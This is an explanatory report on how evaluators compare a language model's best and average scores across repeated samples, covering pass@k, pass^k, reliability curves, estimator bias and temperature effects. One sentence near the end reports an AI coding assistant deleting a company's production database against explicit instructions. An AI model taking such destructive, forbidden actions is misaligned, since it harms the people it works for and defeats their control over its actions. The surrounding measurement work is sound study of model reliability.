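# Best and average scores across repeated samples: separating what a language model can do from how reliably it does it

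## Why evaluators compare a model's best output with its average

Repeated sampling means giving a language model the same task several times and scoring every output. Evaluators do this because a model can write a correct program on one try and a broken one on the next from identical instructions, so a single try can't show which result is typical. They commonly calculate both the best score and the average score, and many interpret the gap between them as ability that the model has but doesn't show reliably. Whether that interpretation is right depends on how the outputs are generated and scored, and on what "ability" means.

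### Why the same task can succeed once and fail once

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A standard formula turns those scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the output ends.

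The person running the model can change how evenly probability spreads across tokens by setting a temperature, T. The formula divides each score by T before converting it, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token is chosen almost every time, although outputs from real systems can still vary at T = 0.

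Small differences early in an output tend to grow, because each token affects the probabilities of all later tokens. A solution to an equation that opens with "Factor" will continue differently from one that opens with "Substitute", and perhaps only one of them will reach the right answer. Results on the same task can therefore vary, so evaluators use a success probability, p, which is the chance that a single output is correct under fixed settings. Calculating p exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible correct output. There are far too many possible outputs for that, so evaluators sample some and estimate p from the fraction that are correct.

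A model's chance of producing a correct output can differ widely between tasks that look similar. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python, on short programming exercises. A single output had a 0.9 chance of being correct for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005, or one in 200, for one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

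### The best score, the average score and the gap

In this report, an item is one task or question in a test. A sample, or attempt, is one output for an item, or one full run if the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. The grader is the program, person or other model that scores the output. The mean score is the average over all samples, and it estimates the score to expect from one attempt. The peak score is the highest score among k samples on an item. For a whole test, it is the average of those highest scores across items. The gap is the peak score minus the mean score. It is hard to interpret without knowing k, because extra samples can raise the peak but cannot lower it, while the mean settles towards its true value.

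Evaluators look at a model's best output because one real success shows that the model can produce a solution, at least under those settings, while a run of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. On the Codex exercise with a success probability of 0.17, three attempts in a row would all fail 57% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped at three would more often than not record the exercise as beyond the model. On the exercise at 0.005, even a hundred attempts would all fail about 61% of the time. A correct answer can also come from luck, though. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options yields at least one right answer in five tries 76% of the time.

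Someone who asks a model once gets one output and can't pick the best of several. If their tasks resemble the test items, the mean score is the success rate they can expect.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) use two imaginary models in *Beyond Pass@k* to show what the mean leaves out. Model A succeeds half the time on every item, while Model B always succeeds on half of the items and never on the others. Both have a mean score of 0.5, and a single run of each on a hundred-item test would probably look similar. Repeated attempts at the same item reveal the difference. In five attempts, A has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of succeeding at least once and about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of succeeding every time. B gets the same result on an item however many attempts it makes.

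| Attempts per item (k) | A succeeds at least once | A succeeds every time | B succeeds at least once | B succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |

At k = 5, the gap is 47 percentage points for A and zero for B. With pass-or-fail scoring, the gap at any k above 1 is zero only if the model always succeeds or always fails on each item.

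Whether A or B is more useful depends on the job. If someone can easily check outputs and discard the bad ones, A is much better, since it will eventually solve every item. If nobody checks, B may be better, provided its users can learn which half of the items to trust it with. An average score cannot guide that choice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

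Chen and colleagues measured how much it helps to check samples with tests. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the exercises with one sample each. With 100 samples per exercise, at least one passed the tests in 77.5% of cases. When the researchers instead picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the sample with the highest mean token log-probability, it passed in 44.5% of cases. Most of the gain from 37.7% to 77.5% therefore required a way to recognise a correct program.

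### Where the comparison comes from

Work psychologists drew a similar distinction decades before language models existed. In writings on personnel tests from 1949 and 1960, Lee Cronbach separated tests of maximum performance, which measure how well people do at their best, from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does" (quoted in Klehe and Latham, 2008, *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*).

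In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction, previously used for tests, to the work of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned, and the number of voided entries, over ordinary shifts. They measured maximum performance by speed and accuracy during several timed observation periods. Cascio and Aguinis (2001) report in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that the two kinds of measure correlated only slightly, so a cashier who was quick under observation was not necessarily quick on an ordinary day. In *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, Beus and Whitman (2012) pooled the available studies and estimated a somewhat higher correlation of .42, which means that differences in one kind of performance account for about 18% of the variation in the other.

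Sackett and colleagues attribute the difference between typical and maximum performance to motivation. They argue that people perform at their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to try their hardest, and have to keep it up only for a short time. Nearly everyone tries under those conditions, so the remaining differences in performance mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson tested this in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) with 138 people who spent 90 minutes looking up prices on two hardware retailers' websites. In the maximum condition, people tried harder, and their performance correlated less with effort and more with knowledge and skill. Klehe and Latham found a similar pattern among 167 business school students whose classmates rated their teamwork. Ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, while motivation predicted only typical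 performance.

The parallel with language models holds only in part, because the psychologists changed the conditions to bring out a person's best, while repeated sampling keeps the conditions the same and takes the best output. Klehe and Latham list a similar practice among the shortcomings of earlier field research, where several studies treated the highest value a worker reached under typical conditions as maximum performance. Sackett later made the same point with basketball. He defined maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand, so a player who makes seven out of ten free throws when concentrating, and then happens to make ten in a row, has been lucky. (At 70% a shot, a perfect ten comes up about once in 35 sets.) For a model, a closer counterpart to the cashier's timed trial would be a better prompt or better tools.

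Best-of-k scoring took hold in code generation, where a program that passes a sound set of tests works, and someone can keep and use it however many failed attempts came before it. *SPoC* (2019), by Kulal and colleagues, studied how to turn line-by-line pseudocode into programs. It gave each system a budget of trials, and in each trial the system could compile one candidate program and run it on public test cases. The system then had to submit a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests.

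Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues, who credit the measure to Kulal and colleagues, made it standard. They applied it to HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote by hand so that the solutions would not be in the model's training data. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The best temperature depended on k. For one of the smaller models, it was 0.2 when k was 1 and 0.8 when k was 100, because higher temperatures give more varied attempts and only one has to succeed. So if an evaluator tunes the temperature separately for the best and average scores, the difference between them partly reflects the change in temperature.

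Customer service requires reliability, because an airline cannot let a model rebook a passenger eight times and keep the best result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a test in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, follows a written company policy, and changes records in a database. Their program compares the final database with the one correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Another language model plays the customer, so the conversation can vary between runs even though the request stays the same. For such tasks they proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, and contrasted it with pass@k, which they considered suited to discovering solutions.

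On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, just as A has a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of tasks. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, like B, the figure would have stayed at 61%. The actual result lies in between, which suggests that GPT-4o handled some tasks dependably while its results on others varied from run to run.

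Evaluators still make this comparison, though the scores from 2024 are out of date. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that must reproduce a correct series of tool calls, reports both pass@k and pass^k. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts Yao and colleagues' design to Southeast Asian languages, divides the rate of three successes in three attempts by the rate of success on one attempt. Model A would score 0.25 on that ratio and model B would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues use a broader definition of reliability that also covers reworded instructions, tool failures and whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that accuracy had improved a good deal but reliability only a little.

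Evaluators now use the gap between best and average scores to help answer three questions. The first is whether the model can do the task at all, and the best score is the natural evidence for this, provided the successes are real. The second is whether the model will do the task every time. A large gap is a sign that it won't, though pass^k measures this more directly. The third is whether the model could do better than its average with a better prompt, further training or a way of picking out its good outputs. Model A, with its 47-point gap, looks like a promising case for that kind of work. Model B has no gap, so more attempts would add nothing, but a different prompt might still let it solve the other half of the items.

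## Choosing the scores: best, average and every time

When an attempt can only pass or fail, evaluators mostly use three scores: the mean, pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (k successes in k). If an item has success probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The score for a whole test is the average of its items' scores. With k = 1, both formulas give p, so pass@1 and pass^1 are other names for the mean score.

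### Estimating the scores from samples

An evaluator doesn't know p and has only n samples, of which c succeeded. Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k gives a biased estimate. Suppose an item has p = 0.5 and the evaluator draws three samples. The true pass@3 is 0.875 and the true pass^3 is 0.125. The observed rate can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Putting each of these rates into the formulas and weighting the results by how often they occur gives an average estimate of 0.75 for pass@3, which is too low, and 0.25 for pass^3, which is twice the true value.

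The bias comes from the shape of the formulas. As p increases, pass@k rises steeply and then levels off, so an observed rate that is too low lowers the estimate more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it. Pass^k curves the opposite way, so errors in the observed rate tend to raise its estimate.

The unbiased method looks at every group of k samples that the evaluator could pick from the n. Writing C(n, k) for the number of such groups, the estimates are

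pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen and colleagues gave the first formula, and Yao and colleagues gave both. Suppose six of ten samples succeed and k is 3. The ten samples contain 120 possible groups of three. Four of those groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 4/120, or 0.967. Twenty contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 0.167. Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 into the simple formulas would give 0.936 and 0.216. The method is unbiased because each group of three is a fair set of three attempts, so the share of groups with a given result is right on average.

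An evaluator could also draw exactly k samples and record whether any succeeded. This estimate is also unbiased, but each item scores either 0 or 1, so the total varies a lot from one evaluation to the next. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 samples from 200, so their program avoids computing that count and instead multiplies the fractions (1 − k/i) for each i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example above, those are the six fractions from (1 − 3/5) to (1 − 3/10), and their product is 1/30, the same as 4/120.

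There is no unbiased estimate of pass@k from n samples when k is larger than n. The expected value of any estimate calculated from n pass-or-fail results is a polynomial in p, the probability that a sample passes, with degree at most n, but pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which has degree k. A pass@100 score calculated from ten samples therefore depends on an assumption about the other ninety.

The mean and the peak should come from the same samples. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 tasks that involve editing code to set up cloud computing systems, and ran several of the models five times per task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lists an average correctness of 28.8%, a pass@1 of 34% and a pass@5 of 41%. Pass@1 would equal the average if it were calculated from all five attempts, so it probably came from only one attempt per task. The gap at k = 5 is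 about 12 points when measured from the average, but 7 points when measured from the listed pass@1.

### What the gap adds to the mean

On a single pass-or-fail item, the gap between the expected best and average scores is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p, where p is the item's mean score and k is the number of attempts, so an evaluator who knows p can calculate the gap for any k without drawing more samples. With five attempts, the gap is 0.31 at p = 0.1, peaks at 0.53 near p = 0.33, and falls to 0.10 at p = 0.9. A large gap on one item is therefore not separate evidence of hidden ability. The gap is also less informative than the mean. A gap of 0.31 could come from a model that succeeds 10% of the time or one that succeeds about 69% of the time.

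Across a whole test the gap does add something, namely how much the success probability varies between items. This is easiest to see at k = 2, where the gap on one item simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaged over a test with mean score m, it is

gap at k = 2: m(1 − m) − (variance of p across items)

Models A and B from the previous section both have a mean of 0.5. A has the same p on every item, so the variance is zero and the gap is 0.25. For B, the variance is 0.25 and the gap is zero. For a given mean, the gap at k = 2 is largest when all items have the same success probability.

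Pass^2 contains the same information. The expected number of successes in two attempts is 2p, and it is also the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two. Therefore

pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 × mean

A model's pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice its mean, so if two models have the same mean, the one ahead on pass@2 is behind on pass^2 by the same amount. With more than two attempts, models with the same mean can have different sums. A model with p = 0.6 on every item has a pass@3 of 0.936 and a pass^3 of 0.216, which add up to 1.152. A model that always succeeds on 60% of items and never on the rest scores 0.6 on both, for a sum of 1.2.

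The two kinds of score are still linked at higher k, because expanding (1 − p)^k turns one into the other. For instance, pass@3 = 3 × mean − 3 × pass^2 + pass^3. An evaluator who has pass@k for every k up to some limit can calculate pass^k for the same values of k, and vice versa, so the two series contain the same information about how p varies.

### The reliability curve

For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, the reliability curve gives R(τ), the share of items on which the model's success probability is at least τ. Dragoi and colleagues call it Cover@τ. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve for attempts that differ in wording, and its algebra applies unchanged to repeated samples of one prompt.

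Suppose a test has three items with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All three items meet any threshold up to 0.1, so the curve starts at 1. It falls to 2/3 between 0.1 and 0.5, to 1/3 between 0.5 and 0.9, and to zero beyond 0.9. The area under it is 0.1 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.5, which is the mean score. The area equals the mean score on any test, because an item with success probability p counts towards the curve at every threshold up to p and so adds p divided by the number of items to the area.

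Dragoi and colleagues proved that pass@k is a weighted average of the curve's height:

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) R(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

The proof starts with a single item, for which 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero at p = 0 and has slope k(1 − p)^(k−1). Its value at p is therefore the integral of that slope over thresholds from 0 to p, which are exactly the thresholds the item meets. Averaging over items then replaces whether one item meets τ with R(τ), the share of items that do.

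The weights form a standard probability distribution called Beta(1, k). At k = 1 they are equal at all thresholds, so pass@1 is the area under the curve. At k = 5, about 67% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.2. At k = 100, more than 99% is on thresholds below 0.05, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on how many items the model can solve, even if only rarely. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of items the model has any chance of solving, even by a lucky guess.

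The same argument works for pass^k, with weights of kτ^(k−1), which are larger at high thresholds instead of low ones. At k = 5, about 67% of the weight is on thresholds above 0.8. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of items on which the model never fails.

The curve is harder to estimate than either score. With ten samples per item, a model will succeed all ten times on an item with p = 0.9 in 35% of evaluations, and the item will then appear to belong at the far right of the curve. With five samples, an item with p = 0.7 has a 53% chance of at least four successes, which would make it seem to meet a threshold of 0.8. The area under the observed curve is still an unbiased estimate of the mean, but its height at any one threshold may be inaccurate. Faghih and colleagues therefore use "reliable" to mean only that the model succeeded on every version they tried.

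One way round this is to fix the number of attempts as well as the threshold. G-Pass@k, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts succeed. The evaluator can estimate it without bias by counting groups, as before. With six successes in ten samples, 80 of the 120 groups of three contain two or more successes, so the estimate for at least two successes in three is 0.667, between the pass@3 of 0.967 and the pass^3 of 0.167. Setting τ to 1/k or less gives pass@k, and setting it to 1 gives pass^k. As k increases, the score approaches the reliability curve. Dragoi and colleagues, who developed Cover@τ independently, say that Liu and colleagues concentrate on thresholds of 0.5 and above to measure a model's stability, whereas they themselves want to compare low thresholds with high ones.

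### When two models swap ranks

If one model's reliability curve is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k and pass^k are at least as high at every k, because all the weights are positive. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher only when the curves cross.

Faghih and colleagues prove a rule for the simplest case, where two models have the same mean and their curves cross once. For every k, the model with the higher curve at low thresholds does at least as well on pass@k, and the other does at least as well on pass^k.

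A short proof uses the weights. The second model's curve minus the first's is negative below the crossing and positive above it, and the two areas cancel because the means are equal. The difference in pass^k is the integral of this gap multiplied by the weights kτ^(k−1). Because the areas cancel, subtracting a constant from all the weights doesn't change the integral, so we can subtract the weight at the crossing. The adjusted weights then have the same sign as the gap on each side of the crossing. Their product is never negative, so the second model's pass^k is at least as high as the first's. For pass@k the weights fall as τ rises, so the adjusted weights have the opposite signs and the ranking reverses.

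Among 118 pairs of models whose means were within two points of each other, Faghih and colleagues found that the ranking reversed for about half when they required success on all five wordings of a task instead of at least one. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a test of how well agents analyse data to answer questions about cause and effect, reports all three scores, so readers can spot a reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 81.4% and 81.0% of its pass-or-fail tasks on average. GPT-5.5 was ahead on tasks passed in at least one of three runs (94.1% against 88.2%), and Opus 4.8 was ahead on tasks passed in all three (76.5% against 70.6%). The comparison covered only 34 tasks, so each of the last two leads amounts to two tasks and could easily be chance.

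If the curves cross more than once, the rule doesn't apply, and one model can win on both scores. For example, model A might succeed 40% of the time on four fifths of the items and 90% of the time on the rest, while model B succeeds 60% of the time on four fifths and 10% on the rest. The two models have the same mean (0.5), the same pass@2 and the same pass^2. But model A has the higher pass@3 (0.827 against 0.803) and the higher pass^3 (0.197 against 0.173). Its curve is higher than model B's at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and lower between 0.4 and 0.6.

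Dragoi and colleagues also suggest measuring the area by which each model's curve exceeds the other's. For models A and B, both areas are 0.25. The difference between the two areas always equals the difference in the models' means, so it is zero when the means are equal. The areas themselves are useful because their size shows how much the curves of two models with similar averages differ.

### Scores for graded work

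Essays, summaries and data extraction usually get a score on a scale. The equivalents of pass@k and pass^k are then the expected best of k attempts and the expected worst of k. The grouping method works here too. Put the n scores in order from lowest, x₁, to highest, xₙ. The score xᵢ is the best in its group whenever the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it, so

expected best of k ≈ sum of xᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

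The formula for the expected worst has n − i in place of i − 1. Five scores of 40, 55, 60, 70 and 90 form ten groups of three. The 90 is the best in six of them, the 70 in three and the 60 in one, so the expected best of three is 81. The expected worst of three is 46.5, and the mean is 63. If all scores are 0 or 1, these formulas reduce to the earlier estimates of pass@k and pass^k.

On graded work, an evaluator can learn something from the gap on even a single item that the mean doesn't show. A model that scored 63 five times would have the same mean as the one above, but a gap of zero instead of 18. The rule for k = 2 still holds, because the better and worse of two scores are the same two scores in order, so their expected values average to the mean. At larger k, how fast the gap grows depends on the shape of the score distribution, which the next section covers.

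The best score on each item is different from the score of the best whole run. Leban and colleagues, for example, report the best and worst overall scores from three complete runs. If Model A took a 100-item test three times, its best run would typically score about 54%, because luck on individual items mostly cancels out within a run. Its pass@3, which takes the best result separately on each item, would be 87.5%.

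The expected best score depends on k, so some evaluators use a percentile, which estimates a fixed point in the score distribution. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran each instruction ten times and scored the results from 0 to 100. They define a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the 90th percentile minus the 10th. They average both over all instructions. On a continuous scale, these are sensible measures of how well a good run scores and how far apart good and bad runs are.

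Four of their six tasks are pass-or-fail, however, with each run scoring 0 or 100, and there the percentiles break down. When a percentile falls between two scores, common statistical software interpolates between them in a straight line. With ten runs, the 90th percentile is then the second-highest score plus a tenth of the distance to the highest, and the 10th percentile is the lowest score plus nine tenths of the distance to the second-lowest. Converted to a scale of 0 to 1, the possible results are:

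| Successes in ten runs | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over a test, aptitude is close to the share of instructions with at least two successes in ten attempts, and unreliability is close to the share with between two and eight. If a model's success rate fell from eight in ten to two in ten on every instruction, both measures would stay the same. If it fell from nine in ten to eight, the model would become ten times as unreliable. A general fall from 100% to 60% would leave measured aptitude unchanged but greatly reduce measured reliability. This matters for Laban and Hayashi's finding that models in long conversations mainly lose reliability.

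Some evaluators also score the worst runs separately. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from a simulated data service with built-in faults, and scored each run from 0 to 1 by how closely the submitted records matched the true ones. They report the mean score, the worst run's score, the average of the worst 20% of runs, and the share of runs that score at least 0.9. They call this share Reliability@τ, where τ is the minimum score, whereas τ on the reliability curve is a success probability.

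These measures can rank models differently from one another and from the mean. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly equal means of 0.930 and 0.924. GPT-5 had more runs above 0.9 (72% against 60%), but the worst fifth of its runs averaged only 0.720, against 0.799 for Haiku, and its worst run scored zero. On these figures, someone who needs near-perfect records and can redo the failures would pick GPT-5, while someone who has to use every result would pick Haiku.

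The worst-fifth score also mixes the effects of unlucky runs and hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues pooled ten runs on each of five tasks, so the worst fifth is ten of the 50 runs. A model that always failed one task and always did the others perfectly would get a worst-fifth score of zero, even though its results never varied from run to run. Calculating the score for each task and then averaging would separate the two effects.

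### Single-number consistency scores

Several groups have tried to measure consistency separately from how often the model succeeds. In the February 2026 preprint of their study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, calculated the variance of the results, and divided it by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. They defined a task's consistency as 1 minus that ratio. The division was supposed to remove the effect of the success rate, so that they could compare strong and weak agents fairly.

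The division also removes every other difference between items with mixed results. The variance of K pass-or-fail results, calculated with the usual K − 1 in the denominator, is always p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves K/(K − 1), which is 1.25 at five runs, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Every item with mixed results therefore gets 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, or zero if the software cuts off negative values. Items where all five runs agree have no variance and get 1, so the average over a test depends only on the share of unanimous items. In the later version of the paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

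Tarasova and colleagues use a simpler formula with almost the same result. Their Success Consistency is 1 minus the difference between the best and worst scores on a task. On pass-or-fail tasks, it is 1 if all attempts agree and 0 otherwise, so its average is again the share of tasks with unanimous results.

That share falls as the evaluator adds runs. An item with p = 0.9 gives a unanimous result 59% of the time with five runs and 12% of the time with twenty, although the model's consistency hasn't changed. Comparing two models on this score makes sense only if both had the same number of runs.

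The ICML version replaces the ratio with a better measure, (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The score equals 2q − 1, where q is the probability that two runs on the same item agree. It also equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is the gap between pass@2 and the mean, the average score over a test is 1 minus four times the average gap, so anyone who has the mean and pass@2 can calculate it.

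The score needs a correction for small samples. With five runs, an item with p = 0.5 will fairly often produce four or five identical results, and its expected score, calculated from the observed rate p̂, is 0.2 instead of 0. In general the excess is 4p(1 − p)/K. Using 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1) removes this excess but makes some items' scores slightly negative.

| Successes in five runs | Mean | February preprint | ICML version | Best minus worst (*SWE-InfraBench*) |
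|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model that fails a task every time gets the top score on all three measures. If it improved from never solving the task to solving it half the time, its score on the ICML measure would drop from 1 to 0, although nearly every user would prefer the new version. This could also distort comparisons between models. Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well partly because they fail more tasks every time.

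In one of their analyses, Faghih and colleagues divide pass^2 by the mean, which avoids this defect. The ratio is the probability that a second attempt succeeds, given that a first attempt at the same item did. Items that always fail add nothing to either number, so they cannot raise the score. Model A gets 0.5 and Model B gets 1. The ratio still depends on ability, because a model with the same p on every item has a ratio of exactly p, which rises as the model becomes more accurate. I doubt that any score based only on passes and failures could fully separate consistency from ability, since both are functions of p on each item.

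### Which score suits which decision

When a program or a person can easily check the output and failed attempts do no harm, the relevant score is pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the user's budget allows. The average number of attempts needed also matters. For an item with success probability p, it is 1/p, which rises steeply as p falls, so two models with the same mean score can need very different numbers of attempts. Faghih and colleagues describe two models with nearly equal means, one of which needed 28% more calls per solvable item but could also solve more items.

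Pass@k is the wrong score for someone who draws several samples but cannot check them. If the answers are short enough to compare, that person can take the most common one. Whether this works depends on how the wrong answers are spread. A correct answer with probability 0.3 will usually win if the errors are all different, but one with probability 0.45 will usually lose if nearly all the errors are the same. Dragoi and colleagues note that the success rate needed to win varies from problem to problem, so no single point on the reliability curve corresponds to it, and the evaluator has to run the vote and score the result.

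The mean is the right score for a single attempt, and it is also enough in many cases where mistakes are permanent. If an agent issues refunds and each error costs the company about $50, the expected loss depends only on the error rate and the number of refunds.

Pass^k is the right score when the same task has to succeed every time, or when one failure would ruin the whole series. Even a model with p = 0.99 on a task has only a 37% chance of succeeding 100 times in a row. But pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task, whereas the chance of succeeding on k different tasks drawn at random is the mean score raised to the power k. Model B has a pass^8 of 50%, but it would satisfy all of eight customers with unrelated requests only 0.4% of the time. The reliability curve shows what share of requests the model always handles correctly, but not which ones.

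Irreversible actions also differ in how much damage they do, and a pass-or-fail score ignores this. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's entire production database in July 2025, against explicit instructions. Pass^k would count that as one failure, the same as a report in the wrong format. When failures differ this much in harm, the evaluator should grade each run by the harm it causes and use either the expected worst grade among k runs or the average grade of the worst few runs on each task.

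## Drawing the samples and estimating the gap

After choosing a score, the evaluator holds the settings fixed, sets k, and draws n independent samples for each item, with n larger than k. The evaluator keeps every result, calculates the mean and the peak from the same samples, and reports the gap between them with k, n and an error bar.

### Settings and failed runs

A model's success probability depends on the settings it runs under, which for an agent include much more than the prompt. One setting is the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve programs that worked but performed poorly, and tried other harnesses on 25 of the 36 tasks. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one harness and 0.64 with another, which came with a prompt urging the model not to stop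 early. Another setting is the hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a difference of 6 percentage points on the agent test Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. An evaluator who drew half the samples under each setup would get a wider gap between best and average scores because the setup changed.

Evaluators should also write down, before they start, how they will handle runs that break. Re-running only the failures raises the mean, because it can turn failures into successes but never the reverse. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which had agents speed up scientific programs, replaced a run only if the infrastructure or the connection to the model had failed. It scored timeouts and memory crashes that the agent caused. Such rules can change a score considerably. The provider's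 safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. The model scored 59.4% with those runs counted as failures and 65.6% on the other 29 tasks.

Random crashes counted as failures widen the gap, because they lower the mean but hardly affect the best score. A model that would always succeed but loses 10% of its runs to server errors has a mean of 0.9 and a pass@5 of almost 1.

### Temperature

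Lowering the temperature makes a model's samples more alike. If the most likely answer to an item is right, the success probability p moves towards 1, and if it is wrong, p moves towards 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through the case of true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. Suppose that at T = 1 the values of p range evenly from 1/3 to 1. At T = 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is right on the three quarters of questions where p was above 0.5 and wrong on the rest. The mean rises from 0.67 to 0.75, but pass@5 falls from 0.98 to 0.75, so the gap at k = 5 shrinks from 0.31 to zero.

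A lower temperature doesn't always raise the mean score, because choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the best complete answer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which agents resolve real reports of software problems. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at T = 1 but only 20.4% at T = 0. Temperature made almost no difference for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% at T = 0.2 and 63.8% at T = 0.

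The evaluator should calculate the gap between the best and average scores at a single temperature, even if each score is highest at a different temperature, as with Codex.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, as some evaluators do, because it may only move the variation from within questions to between them. If success probabilities on true-or-false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at temperature 1, their variance across questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, half of them become 1 and half become 0, and the variance triples to 1/4. Drawing more samples per question averages away the variation within questions, but not the variation between them.

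### Why runs differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so every run should produce the same text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why this usually fails. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for that size. Token scores therefore shift slightly with the load, which can change the top-scoring token when two are almost tied.

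Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

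Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because a different command returns different information. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of the same model at temperature zero that matched for 93 tokens. Then one searched a specific file and eventually put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature one and token 56 at temperature zero, still very early in a run. Scores on the whole test varied between runs at least as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperatures.

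A gap measured at temperature zero is therefore hard to reproduce, because it depends partly on other people's use of the server. Ten requests sent in a quiet hour may return more similar outputs than ten spread over a day.

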